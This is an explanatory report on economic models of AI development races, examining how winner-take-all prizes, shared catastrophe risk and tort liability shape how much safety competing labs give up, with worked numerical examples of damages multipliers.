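# Winner-take-all prizes and expected liability in economic models of AI races

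## Basic terms of races, prizes and expected liability

Economists build models of AI races to study how much safety competing developers give up when the first to succeed takes most of the reward. The competitors are usually companies, called labs, racing to build an AI system far more capable than any before it. A lab may also expect to pay for harm its system does to other people, and this expected payment is its expected liability. Whether the liability slows a lab down depends a good deal on its size relative to the reward.

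### Races, prizes and safety

The prize (V) is whatever a developer gains from winning, in money or its equivalent. A race is winner-take-all when the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize and the others get almost nothing. Real markets may be milder, since customers can switch to a later product. A contest model, in which rivals spend effort or give up safety to raise their chance of a prize, can represent these milder cases too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a single parameter for how much arriving early improves a lab's odds. At zero, the prize is a lottery in which speed doesn't matter, and at very high values the first lab to arrive wins almost surely. At the value Gan chooses, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

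Developing AI faster can make it less safe because speed and safety compete for the same resources. Safety research runs on the same chips as the research that makes models more capable. It also takes time, so a lab that hurries reaches each new level of capability knowing less about how to control it. A lab may also cut safety testing short to meet a launch date. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by the estate of a teenager who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

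Race models usually reduce safety to one number, the safety level (s), which is the probability that the winner's system causes no disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early example. In its model, a team that slightly lowers its safety level gets a slightly better chance of winning, but also a slightly higher chance that its win ends in disaster. The added danger counts only if the team wins, because a losing team never finishes its system. A team with many equal rivals therefore has less reason to worry about the danger, since it will probably lose anyway.

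That calculation counts only the team's own loss from a disaster. A self-interested developer leaves out the harm to other people, which economists call an externality. In Gan's model, each lab gets the full benefit of its early arrival but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise models two players racing to artificial general intelligence (preemption here means moving first), neither of whom counts the other's ruin when deciding whether to deploy. Its remedy is a deposit that the leader must post in advance and gets back only after a safe deployment. A larger deposit raises the deployment threshold, the value of the technology at which a developer chooses to deploy it.

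### What tort damages are supposed to do

Posting money in advance is unusual. The usual legal remedy is tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them. Damages (L) are the amount a developer would actually pay if its system caused harm.

Shavell (2008) sets out the standard economic argument in *Liability for Accidents*. A potential injurer spends x on care. An accident does harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when the expected total cost, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. An injurer who never pays for accidents bears only the cost of care, and so spends nothing on it. If the injurer must pay h for every accident, they bear the full expected cost and choose the level of care that is best for society.

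The two main liability rules are strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the standard that a court considers reasonable. In the simple theory, both rules produce the same care if courts set the standard correctly and can observe what the injurer did, because meeting the standard costs less than paying for accidents. Unlike strict liability, negligence leads to too much of the risky activity, because a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, and an AI race consists mostly of research and development.

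In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability and negligence with examples. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is strictly liable, because courts class these activities as abnormally dangerous. A driver who hits a pedestrian faces a negligence claim, in which the court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects courts to apply negligence to AI in the same way, examining a lab's precautions but not its decision to train and release a poorly understood system. He therefore wants strict liability for frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time.

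Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about what negligence covers. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can itself be careless. Courts already reason this way about medicines, where a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would excuse a lab that said nobody could have prevented the harm. The drug cases show that courts can judge a decision to release, but both he and Weil are predicting whether courts will do so for AI.

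The two agree that negligence is currently the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Product liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules for defective goods, might also apply, but most states have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities covered by the dynamite rule.

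Compensatory damages equal the harm done, h. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. The damages multiplier is total damages divided by the harm, so a multiplier of 1 means compensation only. If an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, Shavell shows that damages of h/q restore the right incentive. A company that escapes liability three times out of four should therefore pay four times the harm when it is held liable. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that for deterrence courts should ordinarily award such damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The legal test is instead whether the conduct was outrageous or recklessly indifferent to other people's rights.

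### How expected liability falls short

Expected liability is the probability of harm, times the probability of being held liable, times the damages paid. In the textbook case, the injurer is certain to be held liable and pays for the whole harm, so its expected liability equals the expected harm. But some injurers cannot pay, and some are never sued. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists both problems among the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, and there are reasons to expect both with AI.

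Victims may be unable to trace harm to an AI developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. The way a developer releases a model can also make tracing harder. Ramakrishnan points out that a lab that runs a model on its own computers can log what users do with it, while a lab that publishes the model for anyone to download leaves much less evidence. The riskier form of release can therefore make a developer less likely to have to pay damages.

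Proof of fault is another obstacle, because under negligence a plaintiff must show both that the lab was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If a lab skipped a round of safety tests, the plaintiff has to show that the tests would have stopped the release or led to better safeguards, which is hard when nobody can follow how the model works. Many of the experts who could testify have worked for the labs or still hold shares in them. Ramakrishnan thinks the difficulty is manageable, because courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when the usual rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for asbestos. That seems plausible, but courts have only begun to hear cases about these models, and any figure for the probability of being held liable is a guess.

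Liability can also discourage a lab from looking for risks. A careful lab can use test records to defend itself, but a plaintiff can also use them to prove that the lab knew of a risk, which may allow punitive damages. Testing less may therefore lower a lab's chance of being held liable while leaving the probability of harm unchanged or higher.

A developer is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as it would a $30,000 one.

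Weil notes that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still leave the legal system unable to function. He proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, for near misses. If a system did modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done enormous harm, the developer would also pay for the risk of the enormous harm. This works only if near misses are common relative to catastrophes. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there were only ten, Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks.

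### The central comparison

A lab that cares only about its own gains cuts safety when

gain in its chance of winning × prize > rise in its expected liability.

If only the winner's system can cause harm, a lab's probability of causing harm is its chance of winning times 1 − s. Cutting safety therefore raises expected liability both by making the lab's system more dangerous and by making the lab more likely to win and deploy it.

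The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the cited papers. Three equal labs compete for a prize of $1 trillion. One lab can cut safety, which raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points and its system's accident risk from 1% to 2%. The other two keep their safety levels unchanged. If the winner's system causes an accident, the winner is always liable for $1 trillion in damages and can always pay them.

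| | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 33.3% | 38.3% | +5 points |
| Accident risk if the lab wins | 1% | 2% | +1 point |
| Expected prize | $333.3 billion | $383.3 billion | +$50 billion |
| Expected liability | $3.3 billion | $7.7 billion | +$4.3 billion |

Cutting safety gains the lab $50 billion and adds about $4.3 billion of expected liability, so the lab does it. Damages would have to reach about $11.5 trillion to cancel the gain, which would raise the liability ratio (damages divided by the prize, L/V) from 1 in the example to about 11.5. If courts held the lab liable for only half of its accidents, damages would have to reach about $23 trillion.

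The example assumes that the winner keeps the prize after an accident. If an accident also destroyed the prize, the lab would already stand to lose $1 trillion, and damages of about $10.5 trillion would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the accident risk. If the cut had raised the risk from 10% to 20%, with everything else the same, damages of about $1.15 trillion would cancel the gain. Liability is weak here mainly because an accident is unlikely, while the cut always improves the chance of winning.

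Damages equal to the prize do little in a race, even if the harm is also $1 trillion and the lab therefore pays full compensation. In Shavell's account, damages equal to the harm are enough, because an injurer who pays for all the harm and still goes ahead must be gaining more than the victims lose. In a race, however, the gain comes largely from the rivals, an effect Gan calls business stealing. The first lab gains $50 billion of expected prize, and the other two lose the same amount between them. If all three would have built much the same thing at much the same time, society gets nothing in return for the rise in its expected harm from $10 billion to about $13.8 billion.

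The other two labs can do the same arithmetic. If both make the same choice and the advantage cancels out, each lab again has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and the accident risk is 2% whoever wins.

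## What AI race models predict without liability

When every lab makes this calculation, the outcome depends on all of their choices. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own choice. The models below have no courts or damages, so a lab holds back only when it would itself lose something in a disaster.

### Skill, safety and enmity

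Armstrong and colleagues model n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability c uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, then picks its safety level s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. When µ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety. When µ is close to zero, cutting safety decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

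A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies these payoffs to companies. A firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first isn't worth very much, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy it depends on. A winner-take-all prize therefore has roughly the same effect as high enmity.

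Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader has a capability lead of Δ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can match its score only by going down to s − Δ. The runner-up compares two payoffs:

- If it undercuts the leader and wins, its AI succeeds with probability s − Δ, so its expected payoff is s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

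The runner-up gains by undercutting the leader when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. If the top two teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions at all, however mild the enmity. The most capable team wins in each case, and it gives up safety only to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

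The paper also works out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know no team's capability. The table's percentages come from applying the paper's formulas to a race with µ = 1.5 and do not appear in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
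| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Without that information, a team sets its precautions for an average situation. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions almost to nothing. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as in the second and fourth rows.

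Adding teams also raises the danger throughout the table, partly because a close rival becomes more likely. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

### A race in many rounds

Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) developers race over many rounds and react to each other. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves k times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. The faster developer collects a modest profit each round and the prize V at the end, and developers who finish together split the winnings.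 Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers imitate whoever is earning more instead of solving for an equilibrium, and *To regulate or not* calculates which behaviour spreads.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds for p determine the outcome. One of them comes from comparing a pair of safe developers with a pair of unsafe ones. Two safe developers each earn half the prize over W rounds, or V/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish k times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)kV/(2W) per round. The pair therefore earns more by being safe when p > 1 − 1/k.

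However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which is worth (1 − p)kV/W per round, and leaves the safe one with nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, it does better by being safe only when p > 1 − 1/(3k), which is a much stricter condition.

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues argue for regulation only in this range. Above 78%, the risk of a setback is enough to deter developers from cutting corners. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the developers as a group, though this counts only their own payoffs, and a regulator would also care about people outside the race.

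In the model, an unsafe developer also has some probability of being caught and losing that round's profit. Neither threshold includes this penalty, because a round's profit is tiny compared with the prize. In the simulations, the profit is 4 and the prize is 10,000. The penalty matters only in very long races, where the prize divided by the number of rounds is less than the profit from each round. In a race of a million rounds, unsafe behaviour becomes rare once either detection or the setback is likely enough.

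### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

In Han's model, the setback falls on the careless developer, although an extension in which the racers share it gives the same thresholds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a catastrophe that hits every firm. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed in the race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

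The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the risk is so high that a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but the firms race anyway. In an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, doom is worth −100 whoever causes it, and the chance of doom is 60%. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. Losing to an equally reckless rival is worth −60, because the firm faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. The firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, it prefers to be the one. The expected loss from doom is 60 either way, so it doesn't affect whether the firm prefers to win or lose.

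Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous when there are few firms. In the model, a firm can also gain by committing to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. The paper argues that this helps explain why AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

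### When firms can watch and respond

Two firms that can see each other's progress may be able to cooperate to slow down without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show when this is possible. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once the firm passes that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

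A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace g, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races while the other's path stays the same, its own profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger from racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with these two growth rates:

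- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the firms are also impatient enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome for two firms that start level at the edge of safety.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing (keeping to the speed of safety research) are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

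One of the paper's examples falls in the middle range. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both keep to the safe pace and about 0.345 if both race. A firm slightly ahead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. In this case, both firms prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither wants to slow down alone. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because it reduces the growth a firm gives up by waiting.

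Even the pacing equilibrium does not guarantee safety from every starting point. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a rival can see a new model only when the firm deploys it, some months after building it, a firm that starts racing in secret can build up a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, restraint can survive only if the delay between building and deployment is short enough (the exact result also requires a ceiling on the danger). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the time before rivals find out.

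Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a bleaker result in another paper, *Racing to Ruin*, by assuming that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms can race forever in equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. They do so in every equilibrium if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

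### How fast three labs would race

Most of these models show the direction of an effect but not its size. Gan's model gives numerical results for a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They devote a fixed 5% to safety research and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake.

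The model compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff. It also removes, one at a time, the two forces behind the race, which are the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The externality is that each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
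| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. The risk under a common rule falls to 4.1% if every lab also spends 25% of its computing power on safety.

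Gan explains the gap by asking how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab accepts it. He measures this as a cut in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The required cut for a racing lab is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25%, the hazard externality for 0.5%, and the contest for the remaining 7.5%. Under a common rule, delay costs no lab its place in the race, so 0.25% is enough.

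The share of the risk gap that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, were three times as large.

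Damages would address the externality, but the labs would still compete for the prize. If damages made each lab account for all the risk it adds to the other labs' stakes, the 33% row would better approximate their effect.

Several of the headline figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to match this share. He also assumes that the prize makes up half of what is at stake and that the discount rate is 3% a year. From these assumptions, the model calculates the length and risk of the slower paths and how much of the gap each of the two forces explains.

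These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap. Below a risk of about 12%, a contest is no longer needed to explain the race, because impatience and the externality alone push labs past the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though he expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates. A smaller prize slows the race. If π falls from a half to a quarter and κ stays the same, the risk from racing drops from 75% to 49%.

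The common rule is also not the best outcome for society, because it maximizes only the labs' joint payoff, which excludes customers' benefits and any losses that a catastrophe causes outside the industry.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with the President, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

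In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could still make labs put more into safety. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. At the same time, capability research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power, because a safer lab risks less by speeding up. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel about a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

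The missing penalties are only part of the explanation. Gan points out that a law requiring the same four measures would bind the companies but still let them choose their speed. His conclusion follows fairly directly from his assumption that the accord can change only safety effort. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor could slow a lab down by delaying a launch.

A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab kept the promise and cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds every lab.

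### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race. In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitterly hated rival, so a losing team has little to fear from one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models two countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The harm to a country from a catastrophe may exceed the value of a safe victory. If the harm is great enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If it is smaller, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

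Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result also depends on fear of disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, because it appears in every player's payoff. The papers disagree largely about whether a lab can make itself safer by waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader sets the level of danger for both firms, so slowing down immediately reduces its own risk. In Bueno de Mesquita's race, a firm may face much the same risk of catastrophe from a rival even if it waits.

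Information is harmful in Armstrong's model and helpful in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, at least when firms might otherwise hold back. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team that learns it is behind can only use the knowledge to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so a firm that expects a rival to notice and retaliate has a reason not to speed up. *Racing to Ruin* shows that faster news does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait until it has seen its rival stop. Real labs constantly revise their plans, so the models with repeated moves are more realistic on this point.

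In Armstrong's model, close races are the most dangerous because the winner's safety is proportional to its lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, find that a closer race can be safer. In their model, states learn over time and can wait for a safer version of the technology. If enmity is high, a capable laggard cuts corners on safety because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls once it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have a chance, the danger rises when the laggard catches up.

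In most of the models, a race with more labs is more dangerous, but the models differ on how each lab behaves. Gan's baseline divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so as their number grows, each lab takes a smaller share into account and spends more on capability research. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each may spend less, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which have one to five labs. The models also differ on whether rivals follow a lab that slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to. In Gan's model, when one of several equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up.

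## Adding damages to a race

The simplest way to add damages to these models is to subtract them from the prize, since only the winner deploys the system that can cause harm. If winning is worth V and brings an expected liability of D, the labs are competing for V − D. The effect on the race depends mostly on whether D is fixed or grows when a lab cuts safety.

### A slightly smaller prize

Economists often model a race as a Tullock contest, a lottery in which a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If n labs each spend x, one more dollar raises a lab's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). Each lab adds effort until that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly a dollar, which gives

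effort per lab = (n − 1)/n² × prize.

The same expression follows from the general formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which also covers contestants who value the prize differently.

With three labs and a prize of $1 trillion, each lab spends $222.2 billion. Now suppose the winner's system has a 1% chance of causing an accident, for which the winner would certainly pay $1 trillion. Its expected liability is $10 billion, so the labs compete for $990 billion and each spends $220 billion. Damages as large as the prize have cut effort by 1%. To halve it, expected liability would have to reach $500 billion, which at the same accident risk means damages of $50 trillion. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

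The charge reduces effort only because the winner alone pays it. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) studies a contest between two teams in which cheating makes a team's effort more effective. A team caught cheating pays a fine whether it wins or loses. Once both teams have decided whether to cheat, the fine doesn't affect how hard they work, because working harder doesn't change what they owe.

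The fine can still affect the decision to cheat, but it has to be large. Suppose a shortcut would make a lab's work 50% more effective and its only rival is honest. By Wu and Bayer's formulas, the lab takes the shortcut unless the expected fine is at least 11% of the prize. An expected fine of 1% of the prize would stop only shortcuts that make the lab's work less than about 4% more effective. The 11% and 4% figures are this report's calculations, not the paper's, and assume the lab acts as a single decision-maker.

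### Damages in Armstrong's race

In Armstrong's model, a team chooses its safety level, so its expected liability depends on its own choice. Suppose again that every team knows every other team's capability. We add a rule that is not in the original paper, which is that the winner pays damages L if its system causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth V = 1, so L equals the liability ratio, r = L/V.

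The first case is full enmity, where losing the race is worth 0, the same as a disaster. As before, the runner-up can overtake a leader at safety level s only by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ, where Δ is the leader's capability lead.

- If it does so and wins, it gains 1 with probability s − Δ and pays r with probability 1 − (s − Δ). Its expected payoff is (s − Δ) − r(1 − s + Δ), which equals (1 + r)(s − Δ) − r.
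- If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.

The runner-up gains by undercutting when (1 + r)(s − Δ) > r. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which this is not worthwhile:

s = Δ + r/(1 + r), up to a maximum of 1.

The second term equals L/(V + L), the safety level at which the expected prize equals the expected damages. Below that level, winning is worse than losing. Damages therefore set a minimum level of safety even when two labs are tied.

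| Liability ratio (r) | Safety added by damages | Disaster risk, level labs | Disaster risk, lead of 0.3 | Average risk, two labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% | 69% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 20% | 15% |

The last column averages over random capabilities with µ = 1.5, as in the earlier table for this model. When damages are small relative to the prize, raising them by 1% of the prize adds about one percentage point of safety. Damages equal to the prize reduce the risk substantially but still leave evenly matched labs with a 50% chance of disaster. Reducing that risk to 1% would require damages of 99 times the prize. A lab with a lead of 0.3 would reach the same safety with damages of about 2.2 times the prize.

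For any enmity e, the same steps give

s = [r + (1 + r)Δ]/(e + r), again up to 1.

Damages raise safety more when enmity is low, because a lab that still gains something if it loses has less reason to risk paying them. With evenly matched labs and a liability ratio of 0.1, halving the enmity raises the safety level from 9% to 17%.

The extension assumes that the winner is certain to be liable and can pay. If courts would hold it liable only half the time, r must be halved. The ability to pay is a strong assumption because a disaster in this model also destroys the prize, so the winner must pay from other funds.

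A flat charge on the winner would not make this race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by each lab to give away part of the prize if it wins. If labs consider the donated money wasted, the payoffs from winning and losing shrink by the same factor, and safety does not change. The pledge helps only if the losers value what the money does, since that narrows the gap between winning and losing. If labs give away half the prize and value the donations as much as their own winnings, the winner's safety level doubles. But when labs are evenly matched, that level is zero without the pledge, so doubling it has no effect. Damages do better in that case because a lab owes them only after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats liability and prize sharing as complements for a similar reason. Liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive,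 and sharing makes deploying first less rewarding.

### The right damages for a patent race

Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, tort law, and competition*, ask what level of damages would make competing firms go at the speed that is best for society. In their model, n firms race for a patent. The winner sells the new product as a monopolist and the other firms get nothing. Each firm chooses its speed, meaning its chance of success at any moment if no firm has succeeded yet.

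Developing a product faster costs more and leaves less time to find faults, which makes the product more likely to harm someone. Baumann and Heine illustrate the expense with the Xerox 1045 copier, which Xerox hurried through development in the early 1980s to meet Japanese competition. Engineers found a faulty bundle of wires when the copier was already in pilot production. Xerox's automated equipment could not install the redesigned part, and replacing the equipment cost more than $1 million.

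The formula for the best damages comes from comparing a firm's reasons to speed up with society's. Let E be the profit that each firm expects from the race before anyone has won. For each extra unit of speed:

1. The firm is more likely to succeed now and collect the monopoly profit. Society values this too.
2. Success ends the race, so the firm gives up its own position in it, which was worth E. The firm takes this into account.
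3. Success also wipes out the positions of the other n − 1 firms, each worth E. Society counts this loss of (n − 1)E, but the firm doesn't.
4. The product becomes more dangerous. If a 1% rise in speed raises the accident probability by ε%, the added cost is ε times the expected harm from launching the product. Compensatory damages already make the firm pay for this.

To correct the firm's choice, the part of the damages above compensation must make up for the loss in step 3. If m is the damages multiplier, this requires (m − 1) × ε × expected harm = (n − 1)E, or

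m = 1 + (n − 1)/ε × E/expected harm.

With only one firm, the multiplier is 1 and compensation is enough. With two or more, compensation is too little, even though the winner is certain to be liable and pays for all the harm, because accident victims' claims don't include the other firms' lost profits. Those profits are lost to business stealing, which also drives the race in Gan's model.

Suppose that three firms each expect $300 billion from the race, that the expected harm from a launch is $10 billion, and that ε is 1. The multiplier is then

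1 + (2/1) × (300/10) = 61.

If the $10 billion in expected harm is a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, a multiplier of 61 means the winner would owe $61 trillion after an accident. The inputs are illustrative, but any race with a large prize and a small expected harm gives a large multiplier. Halving the expected harm, with everything else the same, nearly doubles the multiplier to 121.

This reason for punitive damages differs from the one Polinsky and Shavell accept, which is that some injurers escape liability. When both reasons apply, their damages multipliers are multiplied together. If courts held the winner liable for only half of its accidents, the damages in the example would have to double to 122 times the harm.

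Competition increases the multiplier in two ways. With more rivals, more firms lose when one succeeds. As firms enter, the best speed for society also falls, while the speed firms choose rises. Baumann and Heine also find that each firm speeds up when its rivals do, so damages that slow one firm give the others less reason to hurry.

A similar calculation with Gan's model, not made in his paper, gives smaller multipliers. A racing lab that counted all the danger it adds would still accept a month of delay only if the delay cut the cumulative hazard by 2.75%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. The lab would therefore have to count the danger 11 times over to choose the common rule's pace. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the multiplier is about 2.3, because the contest then has a weaker effect. The multiplier of 61 is larger mainly because that example combines a very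 large prize with a small expected harm, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model is likely and destroys everything the labs have at stake.

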